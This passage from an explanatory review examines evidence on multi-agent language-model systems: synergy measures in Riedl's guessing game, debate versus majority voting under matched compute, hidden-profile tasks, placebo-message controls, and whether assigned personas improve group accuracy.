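The pooled result therefore supports a claim about the 600 groups collectively. It does not identify which groups were synergistic, or show that a typical group was clearly so. Pooling also accumulates errors. If the shuffle removes something besides synergy, such as the agents' own habits, a small bias in every group can produce a tiny pooled p-value. (For the general question of how many runs an experiment needs, see "How can an effect of conversation be told from chance?")

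Riedl also tested whether the corrected scores were typically above zero, and they were in all three conditions. The evidence was strongest in the plain condition and weakest in the theory-of-mind condition, where the p-value was 0.02.

The feedback in the game could explain positive scores on the practical test. When the total is too high, the program tells every agent so, and they all tend to guess lower. The current total then predicts the next one because all the agents respond to the same feedback about it. In an invented example, ten agents ignore one another. After "too high", each guesses on average 0.3 standard deviations below its fair share, and after "too low", 0.3 above it, with independent random variation. The practical score is about 0.08 bits, and shuffling in blocks of two reduces it to about 0.01. The total carries information that the individual guesses lack, even though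 no agent has adapted to another.

Riedl anticipated part of this objection and compared the groups with simulated agents that halve the range each round. After this correction, the median practical score was still positive, at 0.11 bits. However, the simulated agents all behave identically, without randomness. A closer comparison would use agents that follow the feedback independently and with some variation, as copies of a model at temperature 1 would.

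The emergence-capacity test gave stronger results for individual groups. About 32% of groups passed at the 5% level, with 37% in the plain condition, 44% in the persona condition and 18% in the theory-of-mind condition. With MMI, the overall figure fell to 20%. But this test can find synergy between unconnected agents, and its results depended on the analysis. When Riedl used three categories instead of two and removed steady trends over time, the plain and persona groups showed significant synergy and the theory-of-mind groups did not (p = 0.991). When he kept three categories but corrected for the simulated agents instead, only the theory-of-mind groups showed significant synergy (p = 0.025).

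Riedl considers the correction for simulated agents the stricter test because it removes what agents would do if each followed the feedback independently. By that test, the plain and persona results may largely reflect agents reacting to the same signal. The theory-of-mind result is then the best evidence that agents complement one another, but a p-value of 0.025 from one of many analyses is modest support.

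### Pairs, triplets and roles

The conditions differed most sharply on the triplet test. After Riedl corrected for bias, three agents' current guesses gave essentially no information about the group's next error in the plain and persona conditions, but they clearly gave some in the theory-of-mind condition (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Riedl describes the theory-of-mind groups as having settled into a stable, predictable pattern.

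But the third agent added almost nothing to the best pair, since G₃ was around zero in both the persona and theory-of-mind conditions. The stability came from agents aligning in pairs, and Riedl calls the resulting state "informationally redundant". He suggests that agents form no distinct ties with one another because they see only the group's result and each adjusts to that shared signal. Such a group is coordinated and predictable, but this is not evidence of the complex structure that "more than the sum of its parts" suggests.

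Riedl also tested, without using information theory, whether agents took on lasting roles. For each group, he fitted a statistical model in which guesses varied only by round. He then allowed each agent its own average, and finally its own trend over time. If these additions improved the fit significantly, he counted the agents as differentiated. More groups met this standard in the persona condition than in the plain one, and more still in the theory-of-mind condition.

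Agents in many plain groups differed too, even though their prompts were the same at the start. Riedl attributes this to random variation in the model's responses. An agent that happens to guess low early on sees that guess in its history, which may influence what it does next. The content of the personas seemed to matter little. No particular character had a detectable effect on success, and groups with more varied characters did no better than groups with similar ones. (The section "Do different personas or styles improve what a group produces?" covers other evidence on personas.)

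### Did synergy help the groups win?

This is difficult to measure because games end when a group succeeds. Struggling groups play for longer and have more time to develop complex patterns, which could make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over only the first ten rounds. About 23% of groups had already finished by then, so he gave more weight to the remaining groups with similarly difficult targets.

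Synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination, with an interaction coefficient of 0.24 and a p-value of 0.014. Synergy went with a higher chance of winning when redundancy was also high, and vice versa. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs both a common direction and different contributions. That fits the game, where agents must all move towards the target but can't all make the same guess.

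The finding is a correlation, though, because Riedl could not assign groups a level of synergy. Riedl also tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved performance by increasing synergy. The estimated effect was positive but just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

### Results with other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. All of them are older or smaller than today's leading models.

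| Model | Wins: plain | Wins: persona | Wins: theory of mind | Pooled p-value, practical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 |

All four models won more often with personas than without. Adding the instruction to think about others then made three of the four win less often.

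Most Llama 3.1 8B groups got stuck swinging between too high and too low. About 3.3% of them passed the practical test individually, almost the same share as with GPT-4.1, but the pooled p-value was 1. The share of groups that pass is therefore a poor predictor of the pooled result. For Gemini, the pooled result was not significant, but the bias-corrected scores were clearly above zero in the persona and theory-of-mind conditions, so two ways of summarising the same test can give different results. The emergence-capacity test was more consistent, with highly significant pooled results for all four models.

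The finding about pairs may not generalise either. For Llama 70B, Gemini and Qwen3, the pooled test of G₃ was highly significant, which suggests that a third agent added information in at least some groups.

A Qwen3 agent might learn that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, then reason in circles because no whole number lies between them. It often failed to conclude that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl had to add a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

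### Measuring information in words

The agents in Riedl's game influenced one another only through a message of "too high" or "too low" about their combined total. A real conversation carries far more information, and its information flow is harder to measure because almost every message is unique. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) address this by using a language model to estimate probabilities. They calculate how well the model predicts a speaker's next message with and without access to the other speaker's earlier messages. The improvement from having access, in bits per token, is their measure of information flow, which they call semantic transfer entropy.

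In one experiment, researchers analysed 3,000 dialogues between two speakers with opposing views. Some speakers were mentally flexible and others rigid. GPT-5-nano wrote each 20-turn dialogue in a single response, playing both parts. Flexible speakers had more influence on what their partners said next, at 0.52 bits per token against 0.46 for rigid ones. The researchers present this as a check that their measure of influence responds to conversational style, which it does. But the measure also showed information flowing between speakers when one model had written both, so a transcript alone cannot show that separate agents influenced each other.

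Goodall and colleagues also applied the decomposition to student essays, where two premises supported a claim. With MMI, they found an average of 0.32 bits of synergy per token, but redundancy outweighed it, so the premises together gave 0.34 bits less than the sum of what each gave alone. A researcher could therefore truthfully report "positive synergy" for these essays even though the whole was less than the sum of its parts.

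### Should claims of emergence depend on this framework?

Riedl and Rosas argue in their October 2026 paper that researchers should use a shared test for emergence, such as theirs, which counts behaviour as emergent only if it carries synergy. Without a shared test, they argue, researchers cannot compare their claims or even properly disagree about them. They want the same test to cover interactions inside a model, teams of agents and people working with AI.

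Riedl and Rosas respond to four alternative views:

- **Simpler measures are enough.** They agree that researchers should keep using established measures. But mutual information by itself mixes synergy with redundancy, and the decomposition helps to clarify what a simpler test has captured.
- **Other summary scores would work as well.** One such score, O-information, gives the balance of synergy and redundancy in large systems at much lower cost. They accept it as a practical substitute but maintain that interpreting it still requires the distinction between the two.
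- **Other theories already describe complex interactions.** Network models, for example, can represent links among three or more parts. According to Riedl and Rosas, these describe the structure of an interaction without identifying what kind of information it carries about a target.
- **Models, teams of agents and human-AI pairs are too different to compare.** They reply that the systems may process information in similar ways despite their different mechanisms, and that experiments will have to settle the matter.

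There is a strong case for a common vocabulary, but a weaker one for treating synergy as a test of emergence, because the XOR coins also have synergy. The criterion is also worded as a necessary condition ("only if"), so meeting it should not be enough to establish emergence, but Riedl and Rosas describe the positive scores in the guessing game as confirming it.

The framework leaves many choices open to researchers. In a conversation, the parts could be agents, messages or individual words. The target could be the correct answer, the group's final decision or the next message. The time lag could be one message or a whole round, and a lag of one message would miss a reply that comes three messages later. Researchers also have to choose a measure of redundancy and a correction for small samples. Each choice can change how much synergy they find, and sometimes whether they find any.

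Riedl and Rosas provide a reporting checklist to make these choices visible. Researchers should justify each choice, try at least one alternative, and explain what their null model preserves and destroys. They should also use a second redundancy measure from a different family, which could plausibly give a different result. The guessing-game study does not meet this last recommendation, because its two measures, I_min and MMI, share the flaw shown by the two-coin example.

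Under the checklist and its accompanying guidelines, researchers should also rule out shared cues and each agent's own habits as explanations, and base causal claims on something they have randomised. Riedl randomised the prompts, so his experiment can show that prompts change how a group coordinates. To show that conversation changes coordination, a researcher would have to randomise whether the agents receive one another's messages.

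## Do agents that talk do better than agents that answer separately?

When every agent has the same question and the same information, groups that talk rarely do better than a majority vote on separate answers, and talking uses more compute. Talking can help more when each agent knows something the others don't, but in experiments agents often fail to share it.

Most of the evidence comes from debate. Researchers can count the votes before the agents read any messages and again at the end, and use the first count as the baseline for answering separately.

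### The original claim for debate

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had three copies of GPT-3.5-turbo debate for two rounds. Each copy first solved the problem alone, then received the other copies' full answers and a prompt to update its own.

| Test | One answer | Majority vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
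| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School maths problems | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge | 63.9% | Not tested | 71.1% |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0% | Not tested | 73.8% |

The paper mainly claims that debate beats a single model. That comparison is a weak test of whether talking helps, since combining several answers usually beats using one even if the agents never talk. Comparing debate with a vote among separate answers is fairer, but the researchers did this for only some of the tests. On the school maths problems, debate got four more right out of 100 than the vote did, which could easily be chance, and it used at least six answers per problem where the vote used three. The researchers left the vote out of the general knowledge test, although the questions were multiple-choice and votes would have been easy to count. Debate showed a large gain over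 voting only in arithmetic.

Du and colleagues also noticed that debates nearly always ended in agreement, sometimes on a wrong answer that every agent confidently endorsed.

### Debate against a majority vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) systematically compared debate with voting. It used five agents without personas, all copies of one small model, on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic, everyday reasoning and human preferences. In full debate, every agent read all the others' answers. In sparse debate, each read only some of them, and in centralised debate, one agent combined the answers in each round. The vote counted the five answers the agents gave before any discussion.

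| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B, two rounds | Qwen2.5 7B, five rounds | Llama 3.1 8B, two rounds | Llama 3.1 8B, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full debate | 73.8% | 70.5% | 69.3% | 67.6% |
| Sparse debate | 73.3% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 67.5% |
| Centralised debate | 65.5% | 66.7% | 60.9% | 56.7% |

A single agent averaged 72.0% accuracy with Qwen and 62.0% with Llama. A vote among agents that answered separately averaged 76.9% and 72.4%, higher than any form of debate. In most cases, longer debates made the groups less accurate, with three-round results falling between the two-round and five-round results.

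With Qwen, two-round full debate beat the vote on four benchmarks, tied on one and lost on two. The vote had the higher average only because of arithmetic, where it scored 99% and debate scored 76%. Agents that get a sum wrong rarely give the same wrong answer, so even a few correct answers can win the vote. On the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote won on five of the seven benchmarks, and its lead did not depend on arithmetic. These results are better evidence that debate usually adds nothing to a vote than that it usually does harm.

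Somewhat stronger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5 32B, the vote and the best debate were within half a point of each other on two benchmarks. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods were within two points of each other on four. (For the version of the experiment with personas, see "Do different personas or styles improve what a group produces?")

Choi and colleagues also found a possible reason why earlier studies had more favourable results for debate. A program has to pick out the final answer from each agent's text, and it can miss a correct one. On the school maths problems with Qwen, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0% with an earlier extraction method. When the researchers told agents to put their final answer in a fixed format, the vote came out ahead, with 94.0% to debate's 88.7%.

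### Why counting answers doesn't improve them

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for their results. It uses a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

In their model, each agent assigns a positive weight to every possible answer. Let a be the weight on the right answer and A the total weight on all answers. The agent gives the right answer with probability

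p = a / A

In each round, the agent reads the answers of all N agents, including its own. For every agent that gave a particular answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight. If C agents were right, its new probability of being right is

p′ = (a + C) / (A + N)

All the agents start with the same weights and read the same answers, so they have the same p. On average, then, Np of them are right. Since a is equal to pA, the expected new probability is

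(pA + Np) / (A + N) = p

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so p is 60%. If three agents answer correctly, the weights become 6 and 4, and p is still 60%. If four do, p rises to 70%, and if two do, it falls to 50%. In any one debate p may rise or fall, but its average over many debates stays at 60%.

The proof assumes that agents count answers without weighing the arguments for them, so a carefully argued answer and a lucky guess have the same influence. The theorem therefore shows that counting answers does not make agents more accurate on average, but it doesn't rule out that good arguments do. It also requires each agent's peers to be as accurate, on average, as the agent itself. Identical agents that read everyone meet this condition, but agents in a ring, each reading only its neighbours, may not.

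### How a vote can get worse while the average stays flat

Even if the agents' average accuracy stays the same, discussion can reduce the benefit of voting. Before they talk, the five agents in the example make independent mistakes, so their majority is right 68.3% of the time, as calculated earlier. After one round, they have all updated on the same five answers, so if those answers were misleading, every agent is more likely to be wrong. Overall, a second vote would be right 66.7% of the time, although each agent's average accuracy is still 60%.

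In the extreme case, the agents all copy one answer, and their vote is no better than a single agent's answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves a similar result for agents that imitate one another at random.

Choi and colleagues tested the theorem by tracking the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds. With Qwen, it stayed within about one point on four of the seven benchmarks, but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic and by nearly five points on arithmetic and school maths. The series seems to start after the first exchange of messages. If so, that exchange greatly reduced accuracy on arithmetic, since single agents had scored 81.4% and the first value in the series is 54.0%. The theorem doesn't predict such a drop. It is useful for describing agents that merely count answers, but real agents do not always fit it.

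### What happens when both sides spend the same?

A debate uses far more computation than a single answer. The number of answers understates its computation because the agents also read one another's messages. PACE (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation) is Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's method for comparing groups with baselines fairly. It credits a group with a gain only over a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource, such as tokens. A baseline that used no more than the group is enough to rule out a gain.

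He applied the method to nine published studies. Five of them compared groups with both a single greedy answer (generated at temperature zero) and several separately sampled answers. In these five studies, groups beat the greedy answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat the sampled answers. Only 15 of those 53 leads over the greedy answer had been large enough to distinguish from chance.

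Across eight of the nine studies, groups scored on average 4.2 percentage points below sampled or resource-matched baselines and did not beat them in 74% of comparisons. The ninth study compared accuracy at roughly similar cost and found that groups scored two points higher.

These figures don't show how often conversation helps in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five studies without a search protocol, and six of the nine studies set out to scrutinise claims about groups. One study supplied 180 of the 516 group configurations. The audit also includes Choi and colleagues' results, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

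He also ran a controlled experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge. Five agents debated for three rounds and scored 56.7%. They wrote 15 answers, but the debate used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers, so a vote on 15 separate answers would have used too few tokens for a fair comparison. Voting with the same number of tokens as the debate scored an estimated 58.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.5-point difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 in favour of debate, so the experiment rules out a large gain from debate but not a small one.

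Debate had a clearer effect on agreement. After debating, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when five agents answered separately. The debate cost much more than the separate answers, but that alone would not explain why the agents so often came to share the same mistake. Unanimity after a debate is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than unanimity among agents that have never talked.

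Tran and Kiela (2026) matched a different resource in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave a single agent and several kinds of team the same maximum number of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning towards an answer. The questions required linking several facts, such as identifying a person and then finding where that person's employer was founded. The models were Qwen3 30B, a 70B DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows average accuracy over the four models and two benchmarks.

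| Maximum thinking tokens | One agent | Agents working in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams clearly beat the single agent only when the limit was 100 tokens, which is too few for any of the systems to reason usefully. With larger budgets, the single agent usually matched or beat the teams, and debate was the team method that came closest to it. Setting the same limit did not always equalize the amount of reasoning. In one comparison using Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents working in sequence wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent, which should have helped the team.

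There were two notable exceptions. With 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% on the harder benchmark with debate and 41.9% without it, although a single agent told to analyse the question before answering scored 45.5%. Agents working in sequence also beat a single agent when the researchers replaced 70% of the input tokens with random ones. Tran and Kiela suggest that splitting the work into steps can help filter out misleading material.

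Both papers also make an argument from information theory. Tran and Kiela point out that messages derived from a text can't contain more information about the answer than the text itself. Agents that have all read the same material therefore have no new facts to offer one another. They can still supply reasoning that another agent missed, so experiments are needed to find out whether talking helps in practice.

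### When each agent knows something different

The information argument does not apply when agents hold different facts. Psychologists use *hidden-profile* tasks to study this situation in people. Each group member receives some shared facts, which favour a wrong option, and some private facts. The group can identify the right option only by combining their private facts.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the test for language models. In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. North Hill looks like the worst choice. But each agent also has one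 private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving North Hill, which people can still reach by road. The facts about the river and the dam are an example of synergy as defined earlier, because neither rules out the bridge on its own.

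The researchers tested 15 models on 65 such tasks. Groups with divided facts averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents that received all the facts averaged 80.7%. Before discussion, the agents' separate answers were right only 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. Discussion helped most models, but by very different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 45 points to reach 67.1%, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing. How well a model solved the tasks alone did not reliably predict how well its groups did.

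To find out where the groups went wrong, the researchers compared several ways of organising the conversation on 18 of the tasks.

| Protocol | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent must reveal all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

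The last row shows that the models could combine the facts once they had them. In ordinary discussion, they mostly did not mention those facts and settled on the option that the shared facts favoured. In the structured exchange, each agent had to contribute one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Groups of both models did far better this way than in ordinary discussion, even though the agents did not learn that their information differed.

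Larger groups did not gain more from discussion. With GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups worked on different tasks. In a test on a few tasks, telling one agent to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) gave two agents copies of the same maze with different cells hidden, so they needed each other's information. In one exchange between two Grok 3 agents, the first described its map as rows and columns without explaining the order, and their maps didn't match. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it could see every cell, but agents that talked freely almost never succeeded. Exchanging probabilities could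 work better than exchanging unrestricted text.

The case for conversation is strongest on tasks where each agent has only some of the facts, because agents that answer separately can do little more than guess. But if a program can collect all the facts and give them to one agent, that is simpler and usually more accurate. Conversation is therefore most useful when this is impossible, for example because the facts are private or nobody knows in advance which of them matter.

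### Would irrelevant messages work just as well?

Higher accuracy after discussion on a hidden-profile task doesn't necessarily mean that agents learned anything from one another. The shared facts favour the wrong option so strongly that agents answering separately often do worse than random guessing, so anything that unsettles them may help. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3% on the three tasks that Li and colleagues used to check their design, but random guessing would score 33% on a task with three options, such as the emergency example.

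Researchers can use *placebo messages* to test whether talking helps. These replace the other agents' real messages with irrelevant text. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used them in a hidden-profile task with 200 items and four candidates. All five Llama 3.1 8B agents saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. Each placebo message came from a discussion of a different item, and the program cut or repeated it to match the real message's length.

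| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote on 30 separate answers | 1.0% |
| Vote on five separate answers | 7.7% |
| Debate with real messages | 18.2% |
| Debate with placebo messages | 24.8% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| One agent with all the criteria | 92.5% |

The debate used about as many tokens as the vote on 30 answers and scored 17 points higher. Adding more answers to the vote lowered its score, because most separate answers named the wrong candidate. But the debate scored lower than both the placebo and random guessing, so its lead over voting is not evidence that the agents used one another's facts.

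The transcripts suggest why. In 94% of items, at least one agent left out some of its private criteria. When an agent and its four peers all named the wrong candidate, the agent abandoned that choice 4.4% of the time after real messages, which mostly repeated the mistake, and 63% of the time after irrelevant placebo messages.

The placebo was imperfect because it used 48% more tokens than the debate, and its messages could still point agents towards another candidate, since the same candidate names appeared in every item. The experiment also used only one small model. Random guessing can't explain the much higher scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, or of GPT-4.1 in the structured exchange, so those groups probably did share useful facts.

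The result was different on the MMLU-Pro questions, where all the agents had the same information. Debate scored 56.7% with real messages and 55.0% with placebo messages about other questions, so most of its accuracy there did not depend on what the other agents had written about the question.

### Outside checks

Another way for conversation to help is through a check that can tell good changes from bad ones, such as a program that runs the agents' code. Suppose that in each round, 20% of the agents with a wrong answer correct it and 10% of those with a right answer abandon it. Whatever its starting point, the group's average accuracy then moves towards

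0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10) = 67%

A group that starts at 50% accuracy improves, while one that starts at 80% gets worse. If a checker blocks nine out of ten changes from right to wrong but allows every correction, the group loses only 1% of its right answers in each round, and its average accuracy moves towards 95%.

Choi and colleagues simulated a perfect checker by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds of full debate with Qwen, average accuracy was 82.9% with the checker, 70.8% without it, and 76.9% for the vote. The simulation requires knowing the right answers, so it only shows what reliable checking could achieve. A fair baseline would also give the checker to agents that answer separately, so that it could pick out any correct answer. Some of the positive results in the PACE audit came from comparisons where the two sides had unequal tools.

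Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tried a more realistic version, in which information was divided among agents working on 80 Python tasks with a verifier. Debate scored 8.7 points higher than the placebo, but the 95% confidence interval (−1.3 to 18.8) includes zero, so the result is only suggestive.

### Models that make different mistakes

Different models may also have more to gain from talking than copies of one model do, because their errors are less alike. A common formula gives the number of independent answers that a group of K agents is worth:

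K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent answers, and with a correlation of 0.2 they are worth 2.8.

This benefit also improves a vote, so it does not require conversation. It does not always lead to better results, though. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation fell by 0.175 but the vote's accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

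Talking helps if agents can recognise a better answer when they see it. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT debate with Bard, an early Google chatbot, on 20 maths problems. ChatGPT solved 14 alone, Bard 11, and the pair 17 together, but the test was very small. Pappu and colleagues provide better evidence. In their mixed teams, discussion did twice as well as a vote, but only about as well as the best member alone.

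### Larger models and teams that divide a task

The models in these experiments are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the effects may have changed. The available evidence does not suggest that teams have a greater advantage with better models. Tran and Kiela compared several generations of Gemini without a limit on thinking. Both a single agent and agents working in sequence did better with newer models, but the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. Tran and Kiela also cite work by Yubin Kim and colleagues, who found that teams tend to help less, or even do worse than a single agent, as the underlying model becomes more capable.

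AI companies also build teams in which each agent handles a different part of a task, such as searching a different set of sources. According to Tran and Kiela, Anthropic attributed much of the apparent advantage of such teams to the extra computation they use, in a 2025 article about its own research system. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit did find some gains, though, on searches that agents could run in parallel. Such a team may need little conversation beyond handing out the work and collecting the results, so a good baseline would be agents that receive fixed assignments and don't see one another's findings before a program combines them.

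## Do different personas or styles improve what a group produces?

Giving agents different personas can widen a group's range of ideas, and it sometimes improves the group's votes. There is little evidence that it makes conversation more useful, and in one experiment on school maths it made debate much less accurate.

Personas can affect a group's result in three ways. They can change what each agent answers on its own, since a model told to act as a doctor may do better or worse on medical questions than it would without the role. They can make the agents' errors less alike, so that a vote cancels more of them. They can also change the conversation, for instance by leading agents to raise different points or defend their roles. Only this last effect requires the agents to talk, so experimenters have to separate it from the other two.

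### Debates between agents with different occupations

Choi and colleagues repeated part of their comparison of debate and voting with personas, again using the small model Qwen2.5 7B. For school maths, the team consisted of a general assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. The medical team included a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. An algorithm from an earlier project had selected these roles as the best for college mathematics and clinical knowledge, so they should have suited the tasks. The role descriptions were short. The lawyer was described only as good at law, politics and history, while the doctor's description encouraged creative treatments and mentioned herbal remedies.

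With the earlier results, this gives the four versions of the group needed to calculate the persona-by-conversation effect. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 272 medical questions and 300 maths problems for two-round full debate.

| | Medicine: vote | Medicine: debate | Maths: vote | Maths: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personas | 216 (79.4%) | 219 (80.5%) | 282 (94.0%) | 266 (88.7%) |
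| Personas | 224 (82.4%) | 229 (84.2%) | 281 (93.7%) | 241 (80.3%) |

In medicine, the effect is (229 − 224) − (219 − 216) = 2 questions, or 0.7 percentage points. In maths, it is (241 − 281) − (266 − 282) = −24 questions, a loss of 8.0 percentage points.

Choi and colleagues report no margin of error for the groups. If the four scores in each subject had independent errors, chance would typically move the effect by about 13 questions in medicine and 11 in maths. The medical effect is therefore indistinguishable from zero. The maths effect is a little more than twice what chance would typically produce, which is moderate evidence of harm. All four versions answered the same questions, so the true margins are probably smaller.

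The size of the effect also depended on the protocol.

| Protocol | Effect in medicine | Effect in maths |
|---|---|---|
| Full debate, two rounds | +2 questions | −24 questions |
| Full debate, five rounds | +1 | −26 |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 0 | −3 |
| Centralised debate, two rounds | −11 | −40 |

In maths, the personas hurt results least when each agent read only some of the others' answers, and most when one agent combined all the answers. Combining personas with conversation showed no clear benefit under any of the four protocols.

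### Where the gains and losses came from

Choi and colleagues also tested the agents one at a time, so all three effects can be separated. The next table shows how many percentage points each effect contributes to the difference between the debating groups with and without personas. The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Source of the difference | Medicine | Maths |
|---|---|---|
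| Average accuracy of one agent | +0.2 | −6.7 |
| Extra gain from voting | +2.7 | +6.3 |
| Extra gain or loss from conversation | +0.7 | −8.0 |
| Total | +3.7 | −8.3 |

The maths personas reduced individual agents' average accuracy from 87.1% to 80.5%, but the majority vote made up for nearly all of this loss. This may be partly because the personas made the agents' errors less alike, but a vote also has more to correct when agents make more mistakes. Five independent agents would gain about 11 points from a majority vote if each were right 87.1% of the time, and about 14 points at 80.5%. Accuracy also varied more between personas in maths than in medicine, and in a vote the other agents can overrule one weak member.

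Debate then removed the benefit of voting. After two rounds, the maths team with personas scored 80.3%, about the same as one of its members working alone.

On medical questions, the debating group with personas got ten more right than the group without. Choi and colleagues see such gains as a sign that personas suited to the task may help. But the group with personas already led by eight in the vote, before any agent had read a message.

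A more recent experiment suggests why conversation might reduce the benefit of varied personas. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared a vote by three agents with the results after they debated and after each reconsidered its answer alone for the same number of rounds. Debate improved little on the first vote. With all three models tested, it made the agents much more likely to be right or wrong together, and it increased the share of questions on which they agreed on a wrong answer. Debate would therefore work against personas if they improve a vote by making the agents' errors less alike.

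### Bold and empathetic agents

Occupations may affect what an agent knows or pays attention to. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025) tested personas that differ mainly in temperament. The agents used eight codes, such as greeting, instruction and encouragement, to label 579 short passages from online maths tutoring. Human coders had already labelled the same passages.

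Two agents first labelled each passage separately and then discussed it. If they kept disagreeing, a third, neutral agent decided. Each of the first two had a bold, empathetic or balanced persona. The researchers compared matched pairs, such as two bold agents, with mixed pairs, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. They used six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

Pairs with different personas were less likely to agree immediately in four of the six models. The effect was largest in Llama 3.2 3B, where mixing personas cut the odds of immediate agreement by almost half. But mixed pairs were no more likely to end without agreement, so the difference in temperament only delayed consensus. Raising the sampling temperature made immediate agreement less likely in all six models, and in three of them it also weakened the effect of mixing personas.

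Neither change reliably improved accuracy. Whether the personas matched made no significant difference to how often the final labels agreed with the human ones. Discussion raised agreement with the human coders for only one of the six models, DeepSeek R1 32B, from 89.9% to 90.0%. It lowered agreement for the other five, by as much as 3.9 points.

Borchers and colleagues then looked for benefits in narrower conditions, making 432 comparisons by model, code, persona and temperature. After correcting for the number of tests, they found 70 reliable differences, of which 65 favoured the single agent. The five that favoured discussion all involved one model, OpenHermes 7B, and one code, for feedback that guides a student. The researchers read 150 successful conversations from these conditions and found that the agents gave a reason in only about 80 of 900 turns, so they seldom had an argument to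 respond to even when discussion led to better labels.

These accuracy figures may hide real differences, because most of the codes are rare. Going by the frequencies the researchers report, a coder that never assigned any code would match the humans on about 92% of decisions, more than any of the models did. Better recognition of rare codes would therefore barely change the overall score. The study also can't show what would happen without personas, since even its single agent had the balanced persona.

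### Personas that a model invents

In Kaesberg's study of decision protocols, the model generated personas to suit each task, so three agents may bring different expertise to a question without a researcher choosing the roles.

With Llama 3 8B, the best of Kaesberg's eight decision protocols beat a single agent that reasoned step by step on all seven tests. With the larger Llama 3 70B, it did so on only three. These counts overstate the groups' advantage, because picking the best of eight protocols after seeing the scores favours lucky results. Accuracy also tended to rise with the number of agents on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step everyday reasoning. Kaesberg thinks the personas are the most likely explanation, but his main results include no discussion without personas, and a larger group also has more answers to vote on.

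His other experiments on StrategyQA point to the importance of independent first answers. He averaged accuracy over several decision protocols:

| How the agents worked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The first agent wrote a draft and the others responded in turn | 58.3% |
| The same, but with an instruction to be critical | 59.4% |
| Every agent wrote its own first draft | 62.8% |
| Every agent wrote its own draft, then all revised at the same time | 65.7% |

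Kaesberg noticed that agents tended to improve the first draft instead of offering a solution from their own expertise. A persona can do little for a group if its agent only edits another agent's answer. Telling agents to be critical made their final answers about as varied as parallel revision did, but accuracy hardly improved. Instructed disagreement seems less useful than differences that arise because agents worked separately.

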